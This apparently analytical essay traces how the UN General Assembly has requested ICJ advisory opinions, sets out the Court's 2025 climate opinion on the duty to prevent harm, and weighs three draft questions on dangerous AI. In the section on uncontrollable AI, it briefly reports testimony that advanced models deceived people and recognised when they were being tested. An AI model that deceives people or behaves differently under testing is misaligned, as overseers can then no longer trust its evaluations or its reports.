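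The 2024 request about Israel's obligations to the UN got 50 more votes than the 2022 request. Norway led it, and the other sponsors included Ireland, Spain, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. ABC News' *UN General Assembly asks court to say what Israel needs to provide* described it as a question about the aid that Palestinian civilians needed to survive. Germany, Italy and Britain switched from no in 2022 to yes, as the UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2024) records.

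The narrower subject probably helped, because a government could support aid and the UN's staff without asking the Court to judge the whole occupation. But the war in Gaza had also changed opinion, and it is impossible to tell from the two votes alone how much each mattered. Britain's consent objection did have limits. Britain had cited the lack of consent against the requests of 2003, 2017 and 2022, but it supported the 2024 request although Israel had not consented to that either, perhaps because much of it concerned the UN's own relations with Israel.

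### Kosovo and Chagos

Serbia had no bloc behind it in 2008. It won votes by defending every state's right to put a question to the Court, and by warning that Kosovo could become a precedent for secession elsewhere. The only EU members to vote yes were the five that had not recognised Kosovo (Cyprus, Greece, Romania, Slovakia and Spain). Spain explained its vote as respect for international law, but it also had separatist movements at home. Comoros openly condemned any form of secession. Norway and Iceland voted for the request even though they had recognised Kosovo.

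Several governments that normally support requests about Palestine, including Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Jordan and Malaysia, abstained. The United States opposed the request because it feared that separatists elsewhere would quote the Court's answer. Both sides therefore worried about precedents for secession, but they disagreed about whether an opinion would discourage secession.

Mauritius, unlike Serbia, had the support of a bloc. The African Group, which represents Africa's UN members, introduced the Chagos request, and the Southern African Development Community, a regional organisation, also spoke for it. In the roll call of the UN General Assembly's *Request for an advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2017), 50 of Africa's 54 members voted yes and the other four did not vote. Fewer than half of the African members had supported Serbia's request. The Group had delayed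 the Chagos vote to give Britain and Mauritius time to negotiate, so its members could say that diplomacy had been tried. Kenya's delegate also questioned why anyone would find an advisory opinion so objectionable.

Britain answered that the dispute was bilateral and that asking the Court for an opinion would set a "dangerous precedent", as GPIL's *Abstention from vote on Chagos Archipelago advisory opinion* recounts. Of Britain's 27 EU partners, 22 abstained and four voted no. Only Cyprus, a former colony where Britain had kept two military bases, voted yes. Germany said its abstention implied no view on the law.

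Russia, China, Spain and Singapore had all voted for the Kosovo request but abstained on Chagos. Singapore said it had abstained on the wall request in 2003 because it worried about the wider implications of taking such a dispute to the Court. In 2008 it voted for the Kosovo request because it was more worried about the precedent of Kosovo's independence. China expressed sympathy for Mauritius but recommended bilateral talks, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Seeking International Court’s Advisory Opinion on Pre-independence Separation*. A year earlier China had rejected an arbitral award on its claims in the South China Sea, which gave it a reason to prefer bilateral talks, though its delegate did not mention the award.

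India weighed its own security concerns in the Indian Ocean against its support for decolonisation and voted for Mauritius. Decolonisation gave many governments a reason to vote yes that did not depend on their view of the base or of Britain. Serbia's appeal to territorial integrity gave a different group of states a similar reason to vote yes.

### The climate campaign

Palau, a Pacific island state, tried around 2011 to get the Assembly to request an opinion on climate change, but failed. The campaign that succeeded began in 2019 with 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific in Vanuatu, who called themselves Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change. The organisation's director, Vishal Prasad, describes how it started in Amnesty International's *For us, almost everything is at stake*. Only a state could introduce a resolution, so the students first had to persuade a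 government.

Vanuatu agreed to lead, though it had abstained on most of the earlier requests about weapons and territory and had no bloc of its own as large as the African Group. The students found allies abroad through climate summits, online meetings and group chats. By the UN climate conference of November 2021, a second network, World's Youth for Climate Justice, was campaigning alongside Vanuatu's diplomats. Australia, which had not voted for any of the five earlier requests, joined the supporters through the Pacific Islands Forum. By the November 2022 conference, dozens of governments supported the request.

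Vanuatu and 17 other states, including Germany, New Zealand, Singapore, Bangladesh, Uganda and Costa Rica, formed a core group to draft the resolution. The group could therefore test wording on governments from every region before the text reached the whole Assembly. The Nation's *Inside the Youth Campaign to Bring Climate Change to the World’s Highest*, by a participant in the campaign, describes an extraordinary number of informal talks. More than 130 states had co-sponsored the text by 29 March 2023, when the Assembly adopted it without a vote. According to The Nation, it was the first request for an advisory opinion to pass by consensus.

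Lando writes that the substance of Vanuatu's questions stayed largely the same while the wording changed to meet other states' concerns. The final text shows clear signs of bargaining. The first question covers the obligations of states in general, and the second covers the legal consequences for states that "have caused significant harm" to the climate. The text identifies the victims, including small island states and future generations, much more precisely than the states responsible. Neither question mentions compensation or fossil fuels, though the phrase "legal consequences" left the Court free to discuss compensation. The preamble, quoted in the Assembly for Peace Handbook's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024), expresses "serious concern" that developed countries had missed their goal of mobilising $100 billion a year for climate action. Poorer countries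 thus got a criticism of rich ones into the resolution without making it part of the questions.

Two other island states, Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu, signed a treaty creating a commission that could put climate questions to the law of the sea tribunal, ITLOS. Lando points out that this route needed no Assembly majority and let them keep more control over the wording. But their questions could cover only the law of the sea convention, and Vanuatu wanted the Court to consider all the relevant law.

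### Why nobody asked for a vote

The climate request named no state, so governments could support it without singling out an ally. The nuclear request named no state either and still met strong opposition, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Only a few governments had nuclear weapons, and they knew that a prohibition would apply to them and their allies. Every country emits greenhouse gases and nearly every country expects to suffer from climate change, so most governments could see themselves as victims as well as possible wrongdoers. The open wording also let each government hope for an answer it could accept.

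Vanuatu also built support by letting other states change its draft, which gave them a reason to defend it. Serbia had told the Assembly in 2008 that its own draft needed no changes, and Britain complained that Serbia had allowed almost no debate. The subject of Vanuatu's request was also familiar, because the Assembly had adopted resolutions on the climate and on the right to a healthy environment in 2022.

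The students' contribution is harder to judge because most published accounts of their influence come from the campaign. The students clearly revived the idea and helped find a government to sponsor it. Palau's attempt suggests that having a sponsor was not enough by itself, and the diplomats then had to win over governments that might have resisted.

Any member could have demanded a recorded vote, but neither the United States nor China, which had not co-sponsored the resolution, did so. With more than 130 sponsors, a vote would only have shown how isolated the opponents were. Their silence did not mean they agreed, and the United States later voted against the resolution backing the Court's opinion.

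### Whether a larger majority helps

The Court says it does not consider how votes on a request were distributed. Judge Oda thought in 1996 that it should, and he listed the lack of "a meaningful consensus" among his reasons for refusing to answer. If the Court's position is right, the size of the vote should not directly affect the opinion.

| Request | Yes share of members | Judges on the main finding | Assembly's first follow-up vote |
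|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo | 40% | 10 to 4 | No vote |
| Nuclear weapons | 42% | 7 to 7 | 115–22–32 |
| Israel's presence | 45% | 11 to 4 | 124–14–43 |
| The wall | 47% | 14 to 1 | 150–6–10 |
| Chagos | 49% | 13 to 1 | 116–6–56 |
| Israel's obligations to the UN | 71% | 10 to 1 on UN relief | 139–12–19 |
| Climate change | Adopted by consensus | Unanimous | 141–8–28 |

The three requests backed by the smallest share of members led to the three most divided opinions. This pattern is suggestive, but there are only seven cases, and the first five shares differ by only nine percentage points. The pattern also disappears when support is measured as a share of votes cast, because Kosovo then has the highest share of the six. Even a firm pattern would not show that judges were following the vote, since governments and judges may divide over the same hard questions, such as secession and nuclear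 deterrence.

Support usually grows once the Court has answered. The wall request had 90 votes and the follow-up resolution had 150, according to the UN General Assembly's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on the legal consequences* (2004). But 144 states had already condemned the wall before the request, so most of the added votes came from governments that opposed the wall but had disliked going to court. The rise on Chagos, from 94 votes to 116, is better evidence that an opinion can win over states, because there had been no similar vote shortly before the request. The yearly resolution on nuclear weapons had 134 votes by 2014, according to the United Nations. After the 2025 opinion on aid and UNRWA, the yes vote rose by only two (United Nations, 2025), because most possible supporters had already backed the request.

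A large majority for a request has not made the state concerned comply with the opinion. Israel rejected the opinion that 137 states had voted to request. Britain signed a treaty giving up Chagos after a request that won 94 votes, but it could keep its base there, while Israel would have had to give up much more.

A government's vote on a request also does not reliably predict whether it will act on the answer. Ireland and Slovenia voted in 2022 to ask about Israel's presence in the occupied Palestinian territory, and both later moved against trade with the settlements. Spain had abstained, but it banned settlement goods too.

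## 2025 and 2026: the climate opinion and the duty to prevent harm

On 23 July 2025 the Court's fourteen judges unanimously answered Vanuatu's question about climate change. The Court's earlier opinions had mostly concerned governments' own actions, such as building a wall or holding on to a colony. Greenhouse gases come largely from power companies, factories, farms and drivers, and their combined emissions cause the harm. The opinion is the Court's fullest account of what states must do about a global risk created largely by private activity, so it is the obvious precedent for a question about AI.

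The full text is in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The Court took only a few paragraphs to decide that it should answer. It recorded no objection based on lack of consent, probably because the question named no state. One participant feared that the Court would be legislating, and in paragraph 48 the Court repeated its 1996 reply that it only states existing law. In paragraph 47 it noted that 132 states had co-sponsored the request and said that this underscored members' interest in it. That remark is hard to reconcile with the Court's usual position that the level of support for a request is irrelevant.

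### When the duty arises

The duty to prevent harm is older than the climate treaties. In 1941 arbitrators held that Canada could not let a smelter's fumes cause serious injury in the United States. In 1949 the Court held that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons confirmed that the duty also protects areas beyond national control.

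Most participants in the climate case accepted that this duty covers climate change. Others argued that it applies only to direct harm across a border, like the smelter's fumes, and not to a cumulative, worldwide process. In paragraph 134 the Court quoted its 1996 sentence about areas beyond national control and concluded that the duty goes further than direct cross-border harm. On its own, the 1996 sentence is a weak answer to the objection, because it shows that the duty protects places no state owns but does not address harm that nearly two hundred states cause together.

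Under paragraphs 274 to 279, the duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, even if no harm has happened yet. Probability and severity count together, so a small chance of very grave harm can presumably be enough. The risk may also come from many acts in many countries, even if no single act would create it. Otherwise, every government could truthfully argue that its own power stations made no difference, and none would have a duty regarding total emissions.

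### What due diligence requires

The duty is one of conduct. In paragraph 135 the Court explained that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent harm, but need not succeed. This standard is called due diligence, and the Court divided it into several elements.

| Element | What a state must do | Paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and enforcement | Regulate public and private operators, and monitor and enforce the rules | 281–282 |
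| Knowledge and technology | Seek the science it needs to judge the risk; use readily available technology, with caution if that creates new risks | 283–286 |
| International standards | Take account of current standards, including some that are not binding | 287–288 |
| Capability | Use all the means at its disposal, which means more from states with more resources | 290–292 |
| Precaution | Act on plausible signs of serious harm without waiting for certainty | 293–294 |
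| Assessment | Study the likely climate effects of particularly significant projects before they go ahead | 295–298 |
| Notification | Inform and consult other states where this is necessary to prevent the harm | 299 |

The standard rises with knowledge, so every state must do more where scientists generally accept that serious harm is highly probable. But a state that lacks the means to obtain the science or act on it may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures.

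The Court also expects more of states with greater wealth and skill. Burkina Faso told the Assembly that it produces 0.12 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases, according to UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026), a record of the debate on the opinion. Burkina Faso still owes the duty, but the Court would expect much less of it than of Germany or Japan. In paragraph 292, the judges said that the demands on a state grow as its economy does, and that limited means cannot excuse undue delay. They did not draw a fixed line between developed and developing countries.

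The Court called the standard of diligence for climate change "stringent", because the danger is serious and well established. It did not set numerical targets, such as how far a state must cut its emissions by 2035. It did hold, in paragraph 300, that whether a state has met the standard is an objective question, so a government cannot settle it by declaring itself diligent.

### Private companies

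Some participants argued that a company's emissions are not the acts of the state where it operates. The Court answered in paragraph 428 that a state must regulate private actors, and that if it fails to take the necessary measures to limit their emissions, that failure is the state's own act.

Governments also make decisions that increase emissions directly. According to paragraph 427, a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to protect the climate, including through its fossil fuel production, exploration licences and subsidies, though the emissions themselves are not the wrongful act. This reasoning makes it fairly easy to connect private pollution to a state, but a claimant then faces the difficulty of showing what proper regulation would have looked like and that the government fell short of it.

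### The agreed science

The judges took their facts mainly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988 to assess climate research. Its experts review thousands of papers for each report, and government representatives go through the summary line by line. Participants in the case agreed that its reports were the best available science, and governments would have found it awkward to dispute findings they had reviewed.

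The Court had rarely had such a good factual record. Missing facts had been a problem in its opinions on nuclear weapons and Israel's wall. In 2025 it could cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for the findings that human activity had unequivocally warmed the planet, with temperatures up 1.1°C by the 2010s, and that more than three billion people were highly vulnerable to climate change.

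These findings established the significant harm that the duty requires. They also supported the stringent standard, since the Court stressed in paragraph 137 that the risk was "indisputably established", and they supplied the link between emissions and harm that a claim for compensation needs. If scientists had been divided, the duty could still have arisen, because precaution requires states to act on plausible signs of danger. But the Court would have had more trouble justifying such a strict standard, and participants would have argued about the facts as well as the law.

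### The duty to cooperate

No state can stabilise the climate alone, so the Court also identified a customary duty to cooperate. It relied on the UN Charter, a 1970 declaration by the Assembly, and the many environmental agreements that call for cooperation. Like the duty to prevent harm, this is a duty of conduct. States must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action, but they do not have to conclude treaties (paragraph 304).

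That is more cautious than the Court's finding on nuclear disarmament, which was that states must negotiate and bring the talks to a conclusion. But the Court also said that states must work towards concrete emission targets or a method for sharing out the effort, and may not present their contributions as purely voluntary and beyond scrutiny. In paragraph 307 it added that the two customary duties provide a legal standard for judging whether existing treaties still serve their purpose and whether states must do more together. A government that complies with every treaty it has signed can therefore still face the argument that those treaties are inadequate and that it must help to improve them.

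### Treaties and custom

Much of the opinion rests on treaties. The section on the three main climate agreements has 97 paragraphs, and the section on customary law has 45. Nearly every state has joined the 1992 framework convention and the 2015 Paris Agreement, which requires each party to submit a national climate plan every five years.

The Court rejected some participants' argument that governments could choose what to put in these plans. It held that each plan must reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", a phrase from the agreement, and that the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The duty to submit a plan is one of result, but the duty to carry it out is one of conduct, so a state that makes its best efforts and misses its target has not broken the agreement.

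The figure of 1.5°C is controversial because the Paris Agreement also contains a higher one. Its parties aim to hold warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In paragraph 224 the Court relied on decisions from the parties' 2021 and 2023 conferences, in which they resolved to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. The Court treated these decisions as later agreements on what the treaty means, which the law of treaties allows it to use in interpretation. That argument is respectable, but the wording of the decisions is close to the original text and does not clearly make 2°C secondary.

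Other participants wanted the Court to apply only the climate treaties, which they saw as a set of careful compromises that displaced all other rules on the subject. The Court replied that a special rule displaces a general one only if the two are inconsistent or the parties intended it to. It found no inconsistency, and it noted in paragraph 170 that the parties could have excluded the general rules if they had wanted to.

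This matters most for a state outside the treaties. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, but under the Court's approach it still has climate duties under customary law. A state that complies fully with the climate treaties has probably met most of its customary duties, though not automatically all of them. A non-party may also meet them by cooperating in an equivalent way. If it does not, under paragraph 315 it bears "the full burden" of showing that its policies comply with custom.

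That burden comes close to holding a state to agreements it has declined to join. The Court answers that treaties and custom are separate, and that treaties only help to show what diligence means in practice. This is sound in principle, but a non-party will find it hard to prove its diligence by any standard except the one the parties have agreed on.

### Breach with many contributors

Under the ordinary rules on state responsibility, a state that breaches one of these duties must stop the breach and still perform the duty. It may have to repeal laws or cut emissions. If it has caused damage, it may also have to repair it, for example by rebuilding infrastructure, restoring ecosystems or paying compensation.

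Some participants thought causation was impossible to prove when everybody emits, and others wanted the Court to presume it. The judges rejected both positions in paragraph 435. A claimant can show that a state broke the law without proving damage, but to get reparation it must prove damage and a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the breach and that damage. To prove the link, it must first show that climate change caused the event, which is often possible with scientific evidence, and then show how much of the damage is due to a particular state.

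The second step is difficult. Suppose a storm does $1 billion of damage to an island, scientists attribute $400 million of that to warming, and one large emitter produced a tenth of the gases responsible. If damage is proportional to emissions, that state's emissions account for $40 million. Emitting is not in itself unlawful, however, so the claimant must estimate how much the state would have emitted had it been diligent. If it would have emitted four-fifths as much, the breach accounts for only $8 million. The figure is smaller still if some of the emissions came before the duty applied to them. The Court left open when the duty began, and about 58 per cent of all human emissions up to 2019 came before 1990.

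The judges did not prescribe this calculation, and another court might do it differently. But they held that an injured state can pursue one wrongdoer without pursuing all of them, and that science can estimate each state's total contribution. They also held that states owe these duties to all other states. Even an uninjured state may therefore demand that a breach stop, although it cannot claim compensation for itself.

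A state with a legal claim against another still needs that state's consent to sue it. The framework convention lets its parties accept the Court's jurisdiction over disputes but does not require them to. Citizens who sue their own government in national courts do not have this problem, though domestic law decides whether they can rely on international duties. The opinion should help claimants who want better regulation more than those who want money, because those seeking regulation can show a breach without proving that it caused any damage.

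### Resolution 80/263

Vanuatu and its partners then asked the Assembly to endorse the opinion. They held eleven rounds of consultations over about four months and softened their text during them. The American delegate acknowledged that changes had moderated it, and Peru's delegate said that the final version took a weaker approach to follow-up by the Assembly. The sponsors settled for a report by the Secretary-General in 2027 and an agenda item in 2028. Vanuatu assured members that the resolution would not assign responsibility to any state or compete with the climate treaties.

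Algeria and others complained that no operative paragraph dealt with the money that rich countries owe poorer ones, although the Court had confirmed that duty. The sponsors replied that reopening the text would upset its balance. The Assembly rejected a package of two amendments, one on finance, by 91 votes to 53, with 20 abstentions. It also voted 100 to 33 against deleting the agenda item.

The draft called on states to comply with their obligations "as identified by the Court". Saudi Arabia proposed an amendment that would have asked states only to take the Court's views into account "as appropriate". The Assembly rejected the amendment by 97 votes to 34, with 26 abstentions.

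On 20 May 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution welcoming the climate opinion as "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law". The vote was 141 to eight, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against, according to IISD (2026), a research institute that reports on UN negotiations.

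Delegates were already using the opinion to bargain. Because it covers every state's duties, nearly every government can quote it against the others. The European Union quoted it to argue that a country's status as developing can change, which puts pressure on large emerging economies. Egypt and Pakistan cited it on finance. Small island states relied on its finding that a state does not necessarily cease to exist if the sea covers its land.

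### Clarification or new law

The United States told the Assembly that the Court had overreached. Its delegate called the duty to prevent harm to the global climate "expansive and unfounded", and said it would interfere with each state's right to run its own energy policy. She also argued that the climate treaties are the only source of climate obligations. Russia objected that duties owed to all states could not become universal without every state's express consent, and denied that 1.5°C was a binding limit.

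Brazil and the Philippines, like Vanuatu, answered that the Court had only clarified duties that states already had. The judges showed restraint on some points. They refused to treat the polluter pays principle as part of the applicable law, because the climate treaties do not mention it and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them. They also declined to discuss compensation for damage from lawful acts. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had already reached many of the same conclusions in its May 2024 opinion about the oceans.

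The critics' objection to the Court's method has merit. In 1996 the Court examined state practice and *opinio juris* before concluding that custom did not ban nuclear weapons. In 2025 it relied mostly on its own earlier decisions and did not carry out a comparable survey of whether states accepted a duty to prevent cumulative harm to the climate.

But in 1996 the Court also applied the general law of war to nuclear weapons, without asking whether states had agreed to each application. It used the same method in the climate opinion. States had accepted a general duty not to let activities under their control seriously damage the environment elsewhere, and the Court applied that duty to climate change, the largest case of such damage. Governments cannot expect a general rule to cover only the problems they had in mind when they accepted it.

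That defence works well for the duty itself but less well for some of what the Court added to it. The lower temperature limit, the burden on states outside the treaties and the standard for judging whether existing treaties are enough involved choices that other careful judges might have made differently. A state that objects to these can fairly argue that it never agreed to them, although it will have to explain why fourteen judges from different legal systems all accepted them.

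Some supporters of the resolution had doubts too. Australia voted for it but said this did not mean it agreed with every part of the opinion. Canada welcomed the opinion but maintained that customary law on climate change was not yet fully developed. Timor-Leste, which also voted yes, said that its vote expressed no *opinio juris*. If many governments share these reservations, the resolution is weaker evidence of custom than its 141 votes suggest.

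## Could the General Assembly ask about dangerous AI?

The General Assembly could ask the Court about dangerous AI if most of the states voting supported the request. As of early December 2026, no state or UN body appears to have proposed this. A few scholars have discussed similar ideas, but this one remains largely undeveloped.

### Proposals so far

In the closest proposal, a legal scholar argued in September 2025 that the Court should rule on autonomous weapons before they replace human soldiers altogether. The Court could do this in a lawsuit or an advisory opinion, building on its 1996 finding that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons.

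Ulgen (2016), in *“World Community Interest” Approach to Interim Measures on “Robot Weapons”*, also looked to the Court, but to the temporary orders it can make while a lawsuit is pending, which Ulgen thought could restrain "robot weapons". In 1973 the Court used such orders to ask France to avoid nuclear tests that dropped fallout on Australia and New Zealand. But a lawsuit needs the consent of the states involved, and the United States, China and Russia have no general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction.

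*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states already have a duty to regulate advanced AI. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which states must act against a severe risk without waiting for proof of how likely it is. The paper warns that it may be hard to find a tribunal with jurisdiction to test this duty, and turns to human rights bodies instead. A General Assembly request for an advisory opinion would avoid that difficulty. *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (Opinio Juris, 2025) looks for lessons in the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals.

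In March 2026 more than thirty experts called for a special session of the Assembly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to the Club of Rome's *Global thought leaders call for emergency UN General Assembly session* (2026). They wanted international oversight of AGI, but the Assembly could also vote at such a session to request an advisory opinion.

### What "dangerous AI" covers

In a request to the Court, "dangerous AI" could mean autonomous weapons or general systems that might cause mass harm. The American Society of International Law's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems & International Law* describes autonomous weapons as ones that, once activated, "select targets and apply force without human intervention". This includes weapons that a person supervises and can override. The Phalanx gun on American warships automatically detects and shoots at incoming missiles. Israel's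 Harpy drone searches an area for enemy radar and dives into it.

A general AI system could cause mass harm if someone used it to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or if people could no longer control it. CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, has published a warning about "uncontrollable systems with no clear way to return to human control". According to Johnson's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned in June 2026 that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users".

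### What the Assembly has done

AI has quickly become a major subject at the UN. In the Assembly's general debate of September 2026, 128 delegations raised it, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). But the Assembly has done much more about military AI than about civilian AI.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
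| December 2023, Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024, Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| November 2025, First Committee | Military AI | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| December 2025, Assembly | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| December 2025, Assembly | AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| November 2026, Second Committee | Governance of civilian AI | 79 | 57 | 47 |

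Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) calls the 2023 resolution the Assembly's first on autonomous weapons. The 2024 resolution led to a meeting in New York in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In December 2025 the Assembly passed a resolution asking negotiators in Geneva to work towards completing the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations" (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). Support seems to have held since then. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* gives what appears to be the result of the autumn 2026 vote in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament.

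The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024) may be the most useful text for a request for an advisory opinion. It affirms that international law, including humanitarian law, applies to military AI at every stage from design to decommissioning, but it expressly excludes civilian AI.

The Assembly has mainly set up places to discuss civilian AI. It created the 40-member scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. The Second Committee, which handles economic questions, has since approved a Russian draft on the subject by 79 votes to 57, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The Assembly was due to take up the draft in December.

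### Who might support a request

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama are the most likely sponsors of a request about weapons. They proposed opening treaty negotiations before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Austria and Ireland also helped lead the resolution that opened the talks on banning nuclear weapons. But none of the seven is in Africa or Asia, where they would need many votes.

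The United States would almost certainly vote against such a request. It has opposed every request since 1994 that went to a recorded vote. In September 2025 its delegate told the Security Council that the country rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). It also turned against the resolution on military AI that year (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

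A vote against a resolution does not always mean that the United States rejects its substance. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. A year later the Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" of nuclear command systems, in a text reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The United States voted against the text, as did France, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Sponsors of a request for an advisory opinion can therefore expect opposition even from some governments that accept the principle behind it.

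Russia would probably oppose a request about weapons, since it has voted against the resolutions on them from the start. Its own draft covered only civilian AI and had Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). Russia presents the UN as the right place to discuss AI, but it may not welcome an advisory opinion on the subject, since it voted against the resolution endorsing the Court's climate opinion.

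China's vote is harder to predict. It abstained in the 2023 committee vote on autonomous weapons, according to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). In October 2026 it called for AI rules centred on the UN (Mills, 2026, *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*), which would make it awkward for China to say that the Assembly had no right to ask. But Chinese companies build some of the most advanced AI, and China would probably prefer rules that governments negotiate, so it seems more likely to abstain than to vote yes.

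Britain has supported formal controls on military AI. In November 2026 Prime Minister Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. A request to the Court could support the same aims, but Britain might see it as a distraction from talks on the compact or a threat to them, and would be more likely to abstain than to sponsor a request.

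The largest group of possible supporters is the countries with little say over AI. Mills cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 states, mostly in the global South, were not represented in any of seven major initiatives on AI governance. Each of them has a vote in the Assembly. But many of them want access to AI at least as much as protection from it. Cuba told the Second Committee that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating and using the technology. Such countries might abstain on a request that looked like a step towards restricting its spread.

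### Three draft questions

- **The ban question.** "Is the development of artificial intelligence that humans may be unable to control permitted under international law?"
- **The harm question.** "What are the obligations of States under international law to prevent artificial intelligence developed or used under their jurisdiction or control from causing serious harm to other States?"
- **The weapons question.** "Can the use of weapons that select targets and apply force without human control comply with international humanitarian law?"

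The Court would almost certainly have jurisdiction over all three questions. Each is about what international law permits or requires, and the Assembly can point to its own resolutions, its panel and its Dialogue to show that AI is part of its work. The UN's telecommunications agency also works on AI, but it would have more trouble, as the World Health Organization did over nuclear weapons.

None of the drafts names a state, so the consent objection would be weak. The objection would be stronger if the Assembly asked about a particular incident. Klare reports, for example, that Pakistan's defence minister described the May 2025 conflict with India as the first use of autonomous weapons by one nuclear-armed state against another. If the Assembly asked about that conflict, it would be asking the Court to judge India's conduct.

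### Whether uncontrollable AI is permitted

The ban question addresses the greatest danger most directly, but it is the worst of the three to ask. Its opponents would say that no one can tell which systems it covers. Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the scientific panel, told the July Dialogue that tests had shown advanced models could deceive people and recognise when someone was testing them. This is good evidence of a risk, but a judge could not determine from it when a system has become uncontrollable, and companies hold much of the evidence that would help.

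A government could also accept a ban but deny that it applied, since no government is likely to admit that a company on its territory is building uncontrollable AI.

Like the nuclear weapons request, the question names no state but is plainly about a few powers, here mainly the United States and China. It might do worse in a vote than that request did, and could fail, because the campaign against nuclear weapons had decades of Assembly resolutions behind it and a ban on uncontrollable AI has none.

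The Court's answer might do more harm than a defeat. No general treaty forbids developing such systems, and asking whether this is "permitted" encourages the Court to look for a prohibition. If the judges found none, companies and governments could quote them whenever regulation was debated, even if the Court added that other duties applied. Serbia's request about Kosovo backfired in much the same way.

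### What states must do to prevent harm

The harm question follows the model of the climate request, so the judges could start from a duty they have already recognised. The question would also cover private companies, which build most advanced AI.

Objectors would have two good arguments. First, the Court has developed the duty to prevent harm mainly for the environment, and a cyberattack or a loss of control over an AI system is a different kind of harm. Second, the climate case rested on agreed science, but the AI panel is new, and part of its June warning was that AI was "outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". The United States said the Court was making law in the climate opinion, and it would say so again here.

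This draft still has the best chance of a large majority. Nearly any country could be a victim of AI built elsewhere, and a large majority has already endorsed the climate opinion, which rests on the same duty. The sponsors could win more votes by mentioning access to AI in the preamble, as Vanuatu's group did with climate finance. They should probably leave out the phrase "legal consequences", which would alarm governments that host AI companies. Consensus looks out of reach because the United States would probably demand a vote.

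The most likely disappointment is an answer so general that every government could claim it already complies. It would be worse if the Court found that the duty covers only environmental or physical damage. States could then argue that they have no such duty over other harm from AI, which is now an open question.

### Whether weapons without human control can be lawful

The weapons question has the firmest legal basis. States widely agree that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and experts in Geneva have worked out many of its requirements. The American Society of International Law lists several, including that a weapon must be able to distinguish civilians from combatants and that its users must be able to anticipate and control its effects.

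In 1995 the United States objected that legality depends on the weapon and the target. That objection is even stronger here, because autonomous weapons range from a ship's gun to a drone that finds and attacks people. Other governments would say the Assembly should leave the subject to the talks in Geneva.

About 160 states now support the resolutions on autonomous weapons, but not all of them would vote to ask the Court for an opinion. In 2003, support for resolutions on Israel's wall fell from 144 votes to 90 when the Assembly asked the Court for an opinion. The same proportional fall would reduce 164 votes to about 102. The request would still pass if most of the states that withdrew their support abstained, as they did in 2003.

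The word "can" is a serious fault in the draft question, because one lawful use would be enough for a yes. A Phalanx gun shooting down a missile over an empty sea puts no civilian at risk, and few judges would call it illegal. If nobody was supervising the gun, the answer would have to be that such weapons can comply, which would suit manufacturers.

The sponsors could fix this by asking what human control humanitarian law requires over weapons that target people. This would leave out missile defences, and the Court would then set out conditions instead of answering yes or no. The new question would also fit with a proposal from August 2026, when the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt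 renewed push for binding global rules*. With that change, the weapons question is the most ready of the three, though it would leave out general AI systems.

### Whether to wait

Governments that want to wait can first argue that the definitions are unsettled. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), says there is no universally agreed definition of AI. The problem is shrinking for weapons, since 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The harm question also depends less on a definition, because it concerns what a system might do to other countries, not how it works. But the lack of settled definitions is a good reason not to ask the ban question, which depends entirely on what counts as uncontrollable.

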